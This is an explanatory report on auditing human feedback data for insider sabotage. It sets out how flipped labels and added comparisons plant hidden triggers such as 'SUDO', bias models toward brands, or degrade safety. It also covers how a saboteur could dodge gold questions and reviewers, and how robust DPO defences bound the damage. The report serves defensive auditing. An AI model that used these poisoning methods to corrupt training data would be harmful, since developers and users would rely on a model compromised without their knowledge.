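# Auditing human feedback data for deliberate manipulation by insiders

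## Human feedback data and the people who can tamper with it

Human feedback data is a record of people's judgements about the answers that AI models give. Companies that build chatbots collect it because nobody has found a formula for what makes an answer good, but most people can look at two answers and say which is better. The data usually consists of comparisons, in which a paid annotator sees a prompt with two candidate answers and chooses one. The recorded choice is called the label. Training a model on these labels, commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes it more likely to produce the kind of answer that annotators chose.

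Training a model on human feedback depends on the labels being genuine. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to the labels, the comparisons, the instructions or the checks on the work. By falsifying part of the record, an insider can change what the model learns. To find such tampering, an auditor has to know how labels affect the model and who handles them before they reach it.

### How a label changes a model

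Nieman Lab describes an annotator on the freelance platform Outlier who reads real, anonymized chats and rates the answers against a rubric. If a user asked for a cover letter, she checks that the letter draws on the experience in the job description and strikes the right tone. When annotators compare two answers, they often mark a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even ratings on an eight-point scale are usually reduced to a binary choice before training. The chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative and may still be wrong, so an auditor often has no correct answer to check the label against.

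Most developers turn labels into training through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired contests. It gives each answer a score and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between the two scores. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then, as Lambert sets it out:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the gap is 2, and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%, that a person prefers A. Scores of 13 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters.

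A reward model is a language model adapted to output such a score. Training adjusts it to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.13 for a label for A and 2.13 for a label for B. The size of the correction is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the other choice. An honest label for A therefore carries a weight of 0.12, and a flipped label (one that someone deliberately records as the opposite of the honest judgement) carries 0.88. At that point in training, one flip offsets about seven honest labels on the same comparison. The labels that the model rated least probable produce the largest corrections, and this kind of training has no built-in mechanism for treating them as suspect.

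The reward model then scores new answers from the main model, and reinforcement learning trains the main model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Annotators never see most of these new answers, so the reward model applies whatever it learned from false labels to them without human review.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the model being trained can also serve as the reward model. An answer's score is a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under the starting model. Each label raises the likelihood of the chosen answer and lowers that of the other, and the step is larger when the model's scores rank the two answers opposite to the label.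 At the start of training the two models are identical, so every score is zero and honest and flipped labels have equal weight. Flipped labels gain extra weight only as the model learns the pattern they contradict.

### From the annotator to the training run

The worked example from here on uses invented figures. A developer has 100,000 comparisons, labelled by 200 annotators who did 500 each, so every comparison has one label. The developer can also order a re-check, which is a second, trusted judgement of a comparison that already has a label. When the original label is honest, an honest re-check gives the same answer 75% of the time. This 75% is the agreement rate, and the other 25% are honest disagreements.

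An annotator records each label in this dataset, a reviewer may correct it, a vendor (the firm that recruits and pays the annotators) delivers it, the developer's data team cleans and stores it, and an engineer's code feeds it to the model. The table shows what each person could typically alter. The answer key consists of the correct answers to gold questions and the trusted judgements that the audit uses. Gold questions are comparisons with a known, clear answer, hidden among the ordinary ones to test annotators.

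| Insider | Flip labels | Add or delete comparisons | Alter instructions | Alter the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Own 500 | Only if annotators write prompts | No | No, but can spot gold questions and tell others |
| Reviewer | Any under review | By rejecting honest work | Informally, through feedback | If reviewers write or grade gold questions |
| Vendor or platform staff | All 100,000, before delivery | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the vendor's own checks |
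| Developer's data team | All 100,000, after delivery | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the developer's audit |
| Training engineer | All 100,000, as the code loads them | Yes, by skipping some | No | Only with access to the audit files |

Annotators have the least reach, and how much they have depends largely on whether they choose their own prompts. If a topic makes up 1% of the dataset and the vendor assigns work at random, each annotator sees only about five comparisons on it. The attacker in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) is an annotator who avoids this limit by writing their own harmful prompts and labelling the answers. This attacker tries to plant a hidden trigger that makes the model behave harmfully when present but leaves it safe otherwise. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies the narrower case in which the attacker can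 flip labels in a fixed dataset but cannot add comparisons. An auditor should ask early whether annotators write their own prompts or only label comparisons they are given.

Later in the pipeline, one person can tamper with the whole dataset. Vendors deliver in weekly batches, according to Lambert, and a typical contract might run for six weeks. Anyone who can write to the delivery files can alter labels in bulk. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study by Entezami and colleagues of a compromised collection platform. Whenever a query touched the attacker's chosen topic, the platform inserted biased comparisons or flipped the preferred answer. The resulting model misbehaved on that topic but still looked satisfactory on others.

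When an insider on the data team discards honest labels on one topic, the deletion looks like routine cleaning, because developers expect to throw out a good part of the early batches for poor quality. An insider can manipulate the dataset this way even if none of the remaining labels are false.

Altered instructions are, to my mind, <br>

the hardest kind of tampering for a re-check to expose. Annotators work from long documents. An annotator's account in The Spinoff mentions lengthy shared files on how to rate answers for accuracy, style and safety, followed by an online assessment. If an insider rewrites a paragraph of such a file, honest annotators will produce the labels the insider wants, and a re-checker who follows the same file will agree with them. Access to these files has sometimes been loose. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* relays a Business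 Insider investigation of the vendor Scale AI, which kept client projects in public Google Docs. Business Insider reviewed 85 documents, including instructions and training data, and some of the files were editable. That was a leak and not a known case of tampering, but the opening was there.

If a saboteur corrupts the answer key for the gold questions used to audit annotators, honest annotators fail and lose their jobs, while the saboteur's accomplices pass.

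The training engineer can reverse labels without changing any stored record. Training code reads each comparison as a chosen answer and a rejected one, and a single line could swap the two in memory for certain topics. Rechecking the stored dataset would not reveal the change.

### Sabotage, carelessness, dissent and forbidden AI use

A label holds one bit of information and does not record why the annotator chose it, so four quite different people can produce the same unexpected label.

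Careless or badly trained annotators are surely the most common of the people who can corrupt feedback data. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on US data workers, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training among their working conditions. In *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, Slashdot's extract from The Guardian, a rater says that guidelines changed too rapidly to enforce consistently. Two annotators who worked a week apart could then disagree because each followed the rules in force at the time.

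An honest dissenter reads the comparison carefully and still disagrees with colleagues about which answer is better. Someone who values short answers, for example, will often differ from colleagues in the same direction, which can look like deliberate manipulation. Discarding these labels would remove information about what people want. "How many labels to check when honest people disagree" covers how much harder honest disagreement makes an audit.

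Annotators who use a chatbot to do their labelling break the rules knowingly, but usually to save effort. Their labels may match a re-check at least as often as other annotators' labels do. The developer is still harmed, because it receives a chatbot's labels instead of the human judgement it paid for.

An annotator who sabotages feedback data knows the honest answer but records the other one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of malicious annotators in content moderation who mark hate speech or misinformation as desirable, so the model learns to let it through. The paper treats inexperience as a separate source of bad labels.

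Recent reporting shows how vendors police the third of these problems. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI and rate and critique the replies. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review. A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that multiple contractors had lost their work for using AI. One shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that employed two of the contractors 404 Media interviewed, said that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

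The projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that 404 Media obtained. Some contractors review the work of others under rules set out in a second document. Reviewers may not use AI, even for grammar or translation, or AI detectors, which the document calls unreliable. They look for signs of AI use such as repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots, and very fast work, and should judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They must not tell the contractors they suspect why, because it is "easier for them to hide if they know what you look for".

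These signs help catch people who rush. A saboteur can take a normal amount of time, write a sensible comment in their own words and flip only the labels that matter. The rule that reviewers keep the signs secret is sound, but the reviewers themselves know the signs, and 404 Media has now published them.

### Why a saboteur is harder to find

It is hard to infer an annotator's motive from their agreement rate. Suppose an honest label matches an honest re-check 75% of the time. An annotator who guesses at random on 100 of 500 comparisons and labels the rest honestly will match the re-check on half of the guesses and 75% of the rest, or 70% overall. A saboteur who flips 50 labels and does the other 450 honestly will also match 70% overall, because a flipped label matches only when the honest label would not have, which is 25% of the time. But the random guesses favour no particular kind of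 answer and largely cancel out, while the 50 flips can all favour the same kind of answer.

The saboteur also chooses which comparisons to mislabel. Flipped labels stand out in a re-check when the comparison is clear-cut, but they are hard to notice on close calls, where honest people split almost evenly. Someone who settles every close call in favour of one company's product can always say it was a matter of taste.

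Knowing the checks helps a saboteur even more, as a case from outside AI training shows. In 2009, members of the online group Anonymous were rigging a poll on Time magazine's website when Time added reCAPTCHA, a test that showed each visitor two words. The system had the answer for one word and used people's answers to decipher the other. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009) describes the group's plan to type the known word correctly and enter the same obscenity for every unknown one. A saboteur who could recognize gold questions would likewise answer them correctly and corrupt the rest of the data.

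The plan to corrupt reCAPTCHA with false entries failed. Luis von Ahn, who led reCAPTCHA, replied that about 200,000 false entries were far too few, because the system served over 400 million tests a week and sent each word to several random users. The attackers were members of the public with no control over which words they saw. A preference dataset with one label per comparison lacks the protection of repeated labeling, and a vendor's employee could get around that protection even where it exists.

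### Known cases

Public evidence of insiders sabotaging AI training is thin, and the best-documented case involves code. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had fired an intern who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with model training. The company then sued the intern for RMB 8 million, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleges that the intern tampered with a research project in June and July of that year because of unhappiness with how resources were allocated, and says that official projects were unaffected. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) adds that an internal memo, as cited by Legal Weekly, mentioned code manipulation and unauthorized modifications. If the company's allegations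 are true, the motive was a workplace grievance, and any large labelling project will have workers with grievances.

Ideology is another possible motive. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that urges website owners to feed corrupted data to the programs that gather text for AI training. A single source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. The corrupted data is faulty code on web pages, so supplying it requires no inside access to feedback labels.

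The closest thing to a public case of label sabotage appears in a few lines of the second 404 Media article. Cox interviewed the three contractors who worked for OpenAI and a fourth who had trained models for various AI companies. The fourth said they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose, to sabotage the training, and at other times chose at random without paying attention. This is a single anonymous account, and it doesn't include the name of a dataset, the number of false labels or any measured effect on a model.

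It was also crude as sabotage. In the worked example, an annotator who always chose the worse answer would match a re-check on about five labels in twenty, compared with fifteen for an honest colleague. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating. In the example, one such annotator controls 500 of 100,000 labels, or half a percent of the data.

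## How many tampered labels it takes to change a model

Since 2023, researchers have tampered with public datasets and trained models on them to test whether a share as small as one annotator's half a percent can change a model. Successful attacks altered between 0.5% and 25% of the data. Much of that variation depends on what the attacker wanted the model to do and whether the attacker could edit prompts as well as labels.

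### What the experiments found

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* planted a hidden trigger for harmful answers by adding the word "SUDO" to some prompts and swapping their chosen and rejected answers. It described RLHF as surprisingly robust. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) left the prompts unchanged and flipped labels to make the model's answers longer, which costs users more when companies charge by length. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added new comparisons that praised or disparaged names such as Coca Cola and Pfizer.

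Later experiments mostly used DPO. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reported successful attacks with 0.5% of the data poisoned. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) ran the same attacks against 22 models. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) includes a test in which the trigger was the subject of AI, and the attacker wanted the model to speak badly of AI without being asked.

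The table gives the main results. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF covers safety, SHP comes from Reddit votes, and UltraFeedback scores answers on four qualities. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Experiment | Dataset | Model and training | What the attacker changed | Share | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
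| *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors* | HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | Llama 2 7B, reward model only | Prompts and labels | 0.5% | Accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell from 73.3% to 42.5% |
| *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors* | Same | Llama 2 7B and 13B, full RLHF | Prompts and labels | 5% | The trigger produced harmful answers, even on new topics |
| Wang and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF | LLaMA 7B, full RLHF | Labels only | 5% | Longer answers than the untampered model's on 73.1% of prompts |
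| Baumgärtner and colleagues | SHP | FLAN-T5 11B, full RLHF | Added whole comparisons | 1% | Praise for the planted name in at least 95% of answers, for four names out of six |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | HH-RLHF, helpfulness part | Same | Added whole comparisons | 4.6% | The same, for all six names |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | Llama 2 7B, DPO | Prompts and labels | 0.5%, selected | Harmfulness of 3.42 out of 5, against 2.26 for a random 0.5% |
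| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Same | Mistral 7B, DPO | Labels only | 25%, selected | About the same harm as flipping a random 50% |
| Fu and colleagues | HH-RLHF | 22 models, DPO | Prompts and chosen answers | 3% | Mentions of a planted name rose by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Fu and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 22 models, DPO | Prompts and labels | 5% | Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points when the trigger was present |
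| *BenchDoor Attacks* | HH-RLHF | Two models, DPO | Comparisons in the training data | 10% | More hostile answers about AI, though the learned preference carried over only partly |

Reward models are much easier to corrupt than finished models. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors*, tampering with 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 212, was enough to make the reward model prefer the harmful answer more often than not when the trigger appeared. Its accuracy on ordinary test questions was still 74.5%, so a routine accuracy check would have missed the problem. Reinforcement learning generally passed the behaviour on to the main model only when 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100, were tampered with, though 3% was enough if the attack covered a single topic (murder) or if reinforcement learning ran for a second pass. The paper suggests that the main model is harder to corrupt because honest annotators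 disagree so often that RLHF already has to cope with many contradictory labels. The experiment assumed that the developer reuses the attacker's prompts during reinforcement learning, which helps the attacker.

Pathmanathan and colleagues report that tampering with 0.5% of the comparisons can be enough to change a model trained with DPO, but only under certain conditions. The attack needed a trigger in the prompts, comparisons chosen for their influence on the model, and several passes through the data. After two passes, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers at 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random tampering. After five, it rated them at 3.42, about the same as the 3.43 for tampering with a random 4%. Choosing the comparisons required a model already trained on honest data. The most influential comparisons for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two models tested, so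 an insider who does not know which model the developer will train would struggle to match this result.

DPO is therefore about as robust as RLHF against random tampering. The estimate for an attacker who can choose comparisons well, however, changed after 2023. In the earlier RLHF experiment, choosing the most harmful comparisons worked little better than choosing at random.

Attackers who can only flip labels have a harder time making a model broadly harmful. Flipping half the labels at random turns the dataset into noise, and even well-chosen flips had to reach 25% of labels to do as much damage. Simpler changes to a model's behaviour take far fewer flips. By flipping 5% of labels, Wang and colleagues lengthened the average answer from 63 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 86. When they instead favoured answers with exclamation marks, the share of the model's answers containing them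 rose from under 2% to 76%. They also made "How", a word already in the data, a trigger for longer answers. The tampered model gave longer answers than the untampered one on 70% of questions beginning with "How" and on 54% of other questions.

The Baumgärtner experiment does not isolate the effect of tampered comparisons, because the attacker's answers were also used in the earlier stage of training, where the model learns to imitate good answers. By the paper's standard, an attack succeeded if, after three rounds of training, at least 10% of answers mentioned the name with the desired sentiment and the share was rising. The attack met that standard in 18 of 24 cases. Planting criticism was harder than planting praise.

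### Why a percentage alone predicts little

The same share of tampered data can have very different effects. Fu and colleagues tampered with 3% of HH-RLHF to make Llama 3 8B mention Tesla in response to a trigger phrase. Mentions rose by 5.6 percentage points when the trigger was "What do you think?" and by 96.6 points when it was "SUDO". Larger models were more resistant than small ones in some model families and less resistant in others.

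The same paper fitted a curve to the effect of different shares, from 0.01% to 5%. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, with the first trigger, the curve is:

ln(f) = 143r − 7.41

Here f is the fraction of answers that mention Tesla, and r is the tampered fraction of the data. On this curve, mentions double with roughly every extra half percentage point of tampering, from 0.06% of answers with no tampering to 0.12% when r is 0.5% and 4.5% when r is 3%. This suggests that, for this model and trigger, small amounts of tampering do very little and the effect then climbs steeply. Fu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from such curves, that even a small amount of tampering can change a model dramatically. The climb could well begin at a lower r with a more effective trigger, so an auditor cannot use the curve to set a general safe limit.

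### The fewest flips that reach a given target

Experiments show that a certain number of tampered labels was enough for one attack, but a better attack might need fewer. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of label flips that would turn the honest reward model into a specific one chosen by the attacker.

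Their reward model describes each answer with n numbers, called features, and scores it by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. Training sets the weights, and the labels affect them only through n totals, one for each feature. Each total is how much more of that feature the winning answers have than the losing ones, summed over all the comparisons. Two sets of labels with the same totals therefore produce the same reward model, so the attacker can use whichever set needs fewer flips.

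A toy case with length as the only feature shows how this saves flips. Suppose honest annotators compared five pairs of answers and chose the shorter answer every time. The answers differ by 100 words in each of the first four pairs and by 400 in the fifth. An attacker could make the reward model indifferent to length by flipping the first four labels, because 400 words of preference for longer answers would then cancel 400 words of preference for shorter ones. Flipping only the fifth label produces the same balance and the same reward model.

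The lower bound in the paper makes this general. Write the attacker's original plan as a list with one entry per comparison, 1 for a flip and 0 for no change. (The sign of an entry depends on the direction of the flip.) Then keep only the part of the plan that affects the totals, which mathematicians call its projection, and call the result p. If the cost is the number of flips, the bound is:

minimum flips ≥ (sum of the squared entries of p) / (largest entry of p, ignoring signs)

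In the toy case, the plan to flip the first four labels has the projection 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. The squares add up to 0.8 and the largest entry is 0.8, so the bound is one flip. The smaller attack meets this bound by flipping one label. In larger simulations the bound was looser, and the paper's upper estimate of the number of flips needed was three to four times the bound.

An attacker needs to flip fewer labels when comparisons far outnumber features, because the flips have to match only one total per feature but can be chosen from all the labels. With 100,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, many sets of flips give nearly the same totals, and some sets are much smaller than others. This freedom can disappear when there are as many features as comparisons. On a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, where the features outnumbered the comparisons used for training, the method did not reduce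 the number of flips needed.

Kusaka and colleagues tested the idea on real data. They started with an attack that flipped 5% of labels to lengthen answers, then looked for a smaller set of flips. The last column below shows how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on untampered labels, before and after this reduction.

| Dataset | Model | Comparisons per feature | Flips saved | Lengthening, before → after |
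|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2 13B | 14 | 8.2% | 25% → 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2 7B | 18 | 10.6% | 29% → 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% → 40% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 2 13B | 31 | 20.0% | 163% → 127% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 2 7B | 39 | 29.8% | 108% → 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% → 27% |

The reductions grow with the number of comparisons per feature, as the theory predicts, but they are modest for an auditor's purposes, since they only lower the 5% to between 3.5% and 4.6%. On HH-RLHF the reduced attack was also weaker, and for Phi-3.5-mini it lost half its effect.

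The mathematics is idealized. It assumes that the attacker knows the dataset and the form of the reward model, that training finds the best possible weights, and that the attacker can adjust the probability of each label smoothly, although a real label is one choice or the other. The main results also keep the features fixed, although developers usually let training change them, as the DPO tests did. When features can change, the theoretical minimum may be far lower, but according to the paper, attacks with so few flips would probably fail in practice. The bound also applies to one exact target. A saboteur who would accept any model that favours a certain company has many possible targets, and some may need fewer flips.

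### A share of the data or a fixed number

An auditor needs to know whether the number of false labels it takes to harm a model grows with the dataset. If it takes 1% of the labels, random checks will find about one false label in every hundred, whether the dataset has 100,000 comparisons or a million. But if 250 false labels are enough in a dataset of any size, one label in 400 is false in the smaller dataset and one in 4,000 in the larger. The auditor then has to check about ten times as many labels in the larger dataset to have the same chance of finding a false one.

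Theory suggests that for preference data the harmful amount is closer to a fixed share of the dataset. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied an attacker who adds invented comparisons to an honest dataset to teach the model a chosen behaviour. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* summarizes the number needed as linear in the size of the honest dataset, so doubling the honest data roughly doubles the number of invented comparisons required. These results also assume simplified models and an attacker who knows the full training set-up and can produce pairs of answers with almost any features.

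A bound in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* suggests why flipped labels would behave in a similar way. It covers a simplified form of DPO with fixed features:

minimum flips ≥ G / (2β)

G measures how strongly the honest data would push the model away from the attacker's target during training, and β is the DPO setting that multiplies the model's scores. Each flip can offset at most 2β of that push. Doubling the dataset with more comparisons of the same kind doubles the push from the data and therefore roughly doubles the minimum number of flips.

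Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, seems to work differently. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger, and that this number barely changed as the models and their training data grew.

None of the label experiments above shows that this finding applies to human feedback, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. A poisoned document can contain the exact text the attacker wants the model to produce, while a flipped label only reverses a choice between two existing answers, and honest labels on similar comparisons counteract it. The two cases are more alike when the attack uses a hidden trigger, because honest comparisons almost never contain the trigger word and so cannot counteract the false labels.

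The little evidence from feedback data is mixed on whether the share or the number of tampered labels matters more. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors*, two passes of reinforcement learning with 3% of the data tampered had less effect than one pass with 5%, even though the two passes included more tampered prompts in total. The paper took this as a sign that the share matters more. But Baumgärtner and colleagues planted praise for most of their target names with 3,500 comparisons in one dataset and 2,000 in another, although the shares differed more widely, at 1% and 4.6%. This proves little, because they chose those amounts and did not look for the minimum. A proper test would keep the number of flipped labels fixed while adding honest data, and none of these experiments did that.

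### Choosing the tolerable number

The tolerable number, K, is the largest number of flipped labels that the developer is prepared to leave undetected. It should depend on the harm the developer fears, because the amount of tampering needed in the experiments differed so much between goals. A reasonable starting point is half the smallest amount known to do that kind of harm. Halving allows for attacks that need fewer flips, like those Kusaka and colleagues found, and for the fact that most experiments tested only a few amounts. The figures below assume ordinary training. Methods designed to withstand a limited number of flips, such as those in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), might justify a larger K ("How much tampering robust training methods can absorb").

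For general degradation, the most useful evidence is a side effect in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, which aimed only to make answers longer. They flipped a random 5% of labels, drawn from comparisons in which the shorter answer had won, and the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 13.7%. In the worked example, 5% is 5,000 labels, so K would be 2,500. An attack on this scale needs several annotators working together, or one person with access to the whole dataset.

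A bias on one topic can take far fewer flips, because only the labels on that topic need to change. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons involve requests for a product recommendation, and each offers a neutral answer and one that promotes a certain company. Honest annotators choose the neutral answer 800 times. An insider would need 301 flips to put the promotional answer ahead, but fewer flips would still shrink the neutral answer's lead. If that lead is the same in all 1,000 comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula puts it at ln(800/200), or 1.39 points. Flipping 50 labels, or 0.05% of the dataset, cuts it by about a fifth, to ln(750/250), or 1.10.

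If the developer considers that much bias harmful, half of it gives a K of 25 for this topic. The auditor then has to sample the topic separately, since a random sample of the whole dataset would contain few of its comparisons. The developer also has to decide in advance which topics to protect this way. Political parties, the company's own products and its competitors are obvious candidates.

A hidden trigger calls for the smallest K relative to the size of the dataset. The smallest amount of tampering that worked in the experiments was 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 212. In the worked example, the equivalent is 500 labels if success depends on the share of labels tampered with, or 212 if it depends on the number. Nobody knows which is right for triggers in feedback data, so the cautious choice is to start from the lower figure and set K at about 100. One annotator who writes their own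 prompts could supply that many false labels in a fifth of their assigned work.

This strict limit makes sense where someone can add text to the prompts, as vendor staff and the developer's data team can in the worked example. If the developer can show that nobody altered the prompts, an attacker has to use words already in them as the trigger, as Wang and colleagues did with "How". That attack used 5% of the labels and also affected questions without the trigger, so the developer could reasonably use the K of 2,500 for general degradation instead.

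## How much tampering robust training methods can absorb

If a training method could tolerate some false labels with little effect on the model, the developer would need to check fewer labels. Researchers express this tolerance as a corruption bound, which states the most that the trained model can differ from one trained on honest labels if at most K of the N labels are false. Depending on the paper, the difference is measured in the model's parameters, the probabilities it gives to different answers, or the quality of those answers.

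A corruption bound protects against an insider only if it holds for every possible choice of K labels to corrupt, because an insider will look for the most damaging ones. Many published guarantees cover only randomly flipped labels.

### Random noise and chosen flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same known probability ε of a flip, independently of the others. Their method replaces DPO's penalty for each label with a corrected one:

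corrected penalty = [(1 − ε) × L − ε × L′] / (1 − 2ε)

L is the ordinary penalty for the recorded choice, and L′ is the penalty for the opposite choice. If ε is 30%, the corrected penalty is 1.75L − 0.75L′. If the honest label for a comparison has penalty H and the flipped label has penalty F, an honest record contributes 1.75H − 0.75F and a flipped record contributes 1.75F − 0.75H. With 70% honest records and 30% flipped, the F terms cancel and the average is H, the same as with clean data.

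The correction makes training more sensitive to random variation in the data. The error bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 30%, the bound is 2.5 times as large, and the developer needs about six times as much data for the same accuracy. The correction works well against random flips. Chowdhury and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels at random and used the correction to train a small language model to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier gave the reviews an average score of 0.99, the same as after training on clean data, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO.

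The cancellation fails when someone chooses which labels to flip. If an insider reverses every label on one topic, that topic has no honest labels to cancel the false ones. The correction also gives each false label more weight. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every label a weight of 0.5, while the corrected version gives it 1.25 when ε is 30%. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a flipped label pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than it would under DPO, and they rely on the honest majority to outweigh it.

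Experiments on robustness often test random errors rather than deliberate manipulation. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025), for example, changed a random 25% of the labels and found that two robust versions of DPO held up better than the others. This is good evidence about how these methods handle careless annotators, but weak evidence about how they handle saboteurs.

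### The impact score of a comparison

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* aims to defend against flips chosen by an attacker. It analyses the simplified DPO from the previous section, in which the features are fixed and training adjusts only their weights. In this setting, flipping a label changes the gradient by an amount that stays the same throughout training. The defence relies on this property, which *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* had used to build attacks. The property also holds for reward models with the same simplification.

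To see why, let p be the probability the model gives to the honest choice. The honest label pushes the weights towards the features of the chosen answer with strength β(1 − p), where β is the DPO setting introduced earlier. The flipped label pushes in the opposite direction with strength βp. Because the directions are opposite, the gap between the two pushes is β(1 − p) + βp, which equals β whatever p is. The weights of 0.12 and 0.88 in the earlier reward model example likewise add up to 1.

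The size of the change therefore depends only on β and on how much the two answers differ. The paper calls this the flip-impact score:

s = β × ‖features of answer A − features of answer B‖

The double bars stand for the length of the list of differences, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Swapping A and B leaves the length unchanged, so a comparison has the same score whether its label is honest or false. The developer can calculate every score before training, without knowing which labels an insider flipped or what the insider wants. A high score means that flipping that label could do a lot of harm, but it isn't evidence that anyone flipped it.

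The scores can't reflect differences between answers that the features miss. In the paper's main experiment, 35,256 of 160,000 comparisons had a score of zero, as if the two answers were identical. This is probably because the software cut off the combined prompt and answer after 256 tokens, so a long prompt left no room for the answer. Flips on those comparisons would have had no effect in the experiment, but they could affect a real language model that reads the whole text.

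### Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K

Trim-K ranks the comparisons by impact score, deletes the K highest and runs ordinary DPO on the rest, without trying to identify which labels are false. Soft-Trim-K keeps all the comparisons but reduces the weight of the top K, with the largest reductions for the highest-ranked. In the main experiment, where K was 48,000, the highest-ranked comparison kept 9% of its normal weight, the one halfway down the top K kept 30%, and those near the cutoff kept almost all of it.

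The bound for Trim-K concerns the average push that the data gives the model at any point in training. Let δ be the highest score that remains after trimming, and S the sum of the K scores that Trim-K removed. For any set of up to K flips, the average push differs from that of the full, honest dataset by at most:

shift ≤ C + Kδ / (N − K), where C ≤ (Kδ + S) / N

C is the harm from discarding clean data, which occurs even if nobody tampered with the data. The other term, Kδ / (N − K), is the effect of the flipped labels that remain after trimming. It assumes the worst case, in which Trim-K removes none of the K flipped labels and each has the highest remaining score. The bound therefore also covers an insider who knows about the defence and flips only comparisons just below the cutoff.

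In the worked example, N is 100,000 and K is 2,500 for general degradation. Suppose β is 1, the 2,500 highest scores average 1.5, and the next highest is 1.2. The surviving attack is then at most 3,000 / 97,500, or 0.031. Discarding clean data adds at most (3,000 + 3,750) / 100,000, or 0.068, for a total of at most 0.098.

Ordinary DPO, which discards nothing, also has a bound. K flips can shift the average push by at most S / N, which is 0.038 here. Since S / N is also one part of the limit on C, the Trim-K guarantee calculated from scores alone cannot be better than ordinary DPO's. Trim-K can still do better in practice, because C is often far below its limit. C is zero if the discarded comparisons push the model in the same way on average as the full dataset. But a developer cannot calculate the true C without honest labels, and the paper says that its theorem does not rank the methods.

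A limit on the shift also limits how far the model can move. The second limit depends on the curvature, μ, which measures how steeply the training penalty rises as the model moves away from its best weights. The weights end up at most shift / μ from those that clean training would have reached. The divergence between the two models' answer probabilities, a standard measure that is zero when they are identical, is at most half the square of that distance. Where the penalty is nearly flat, μ is small and even a slight shift can move the model far. To limit this, the paper adds a second penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the starting model. This raises μ to μ + λ but can also increase the shift by as much as λR, where R is the assumed maximum distance between the weights and their starting values.

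### Results with 30% of labels flipped

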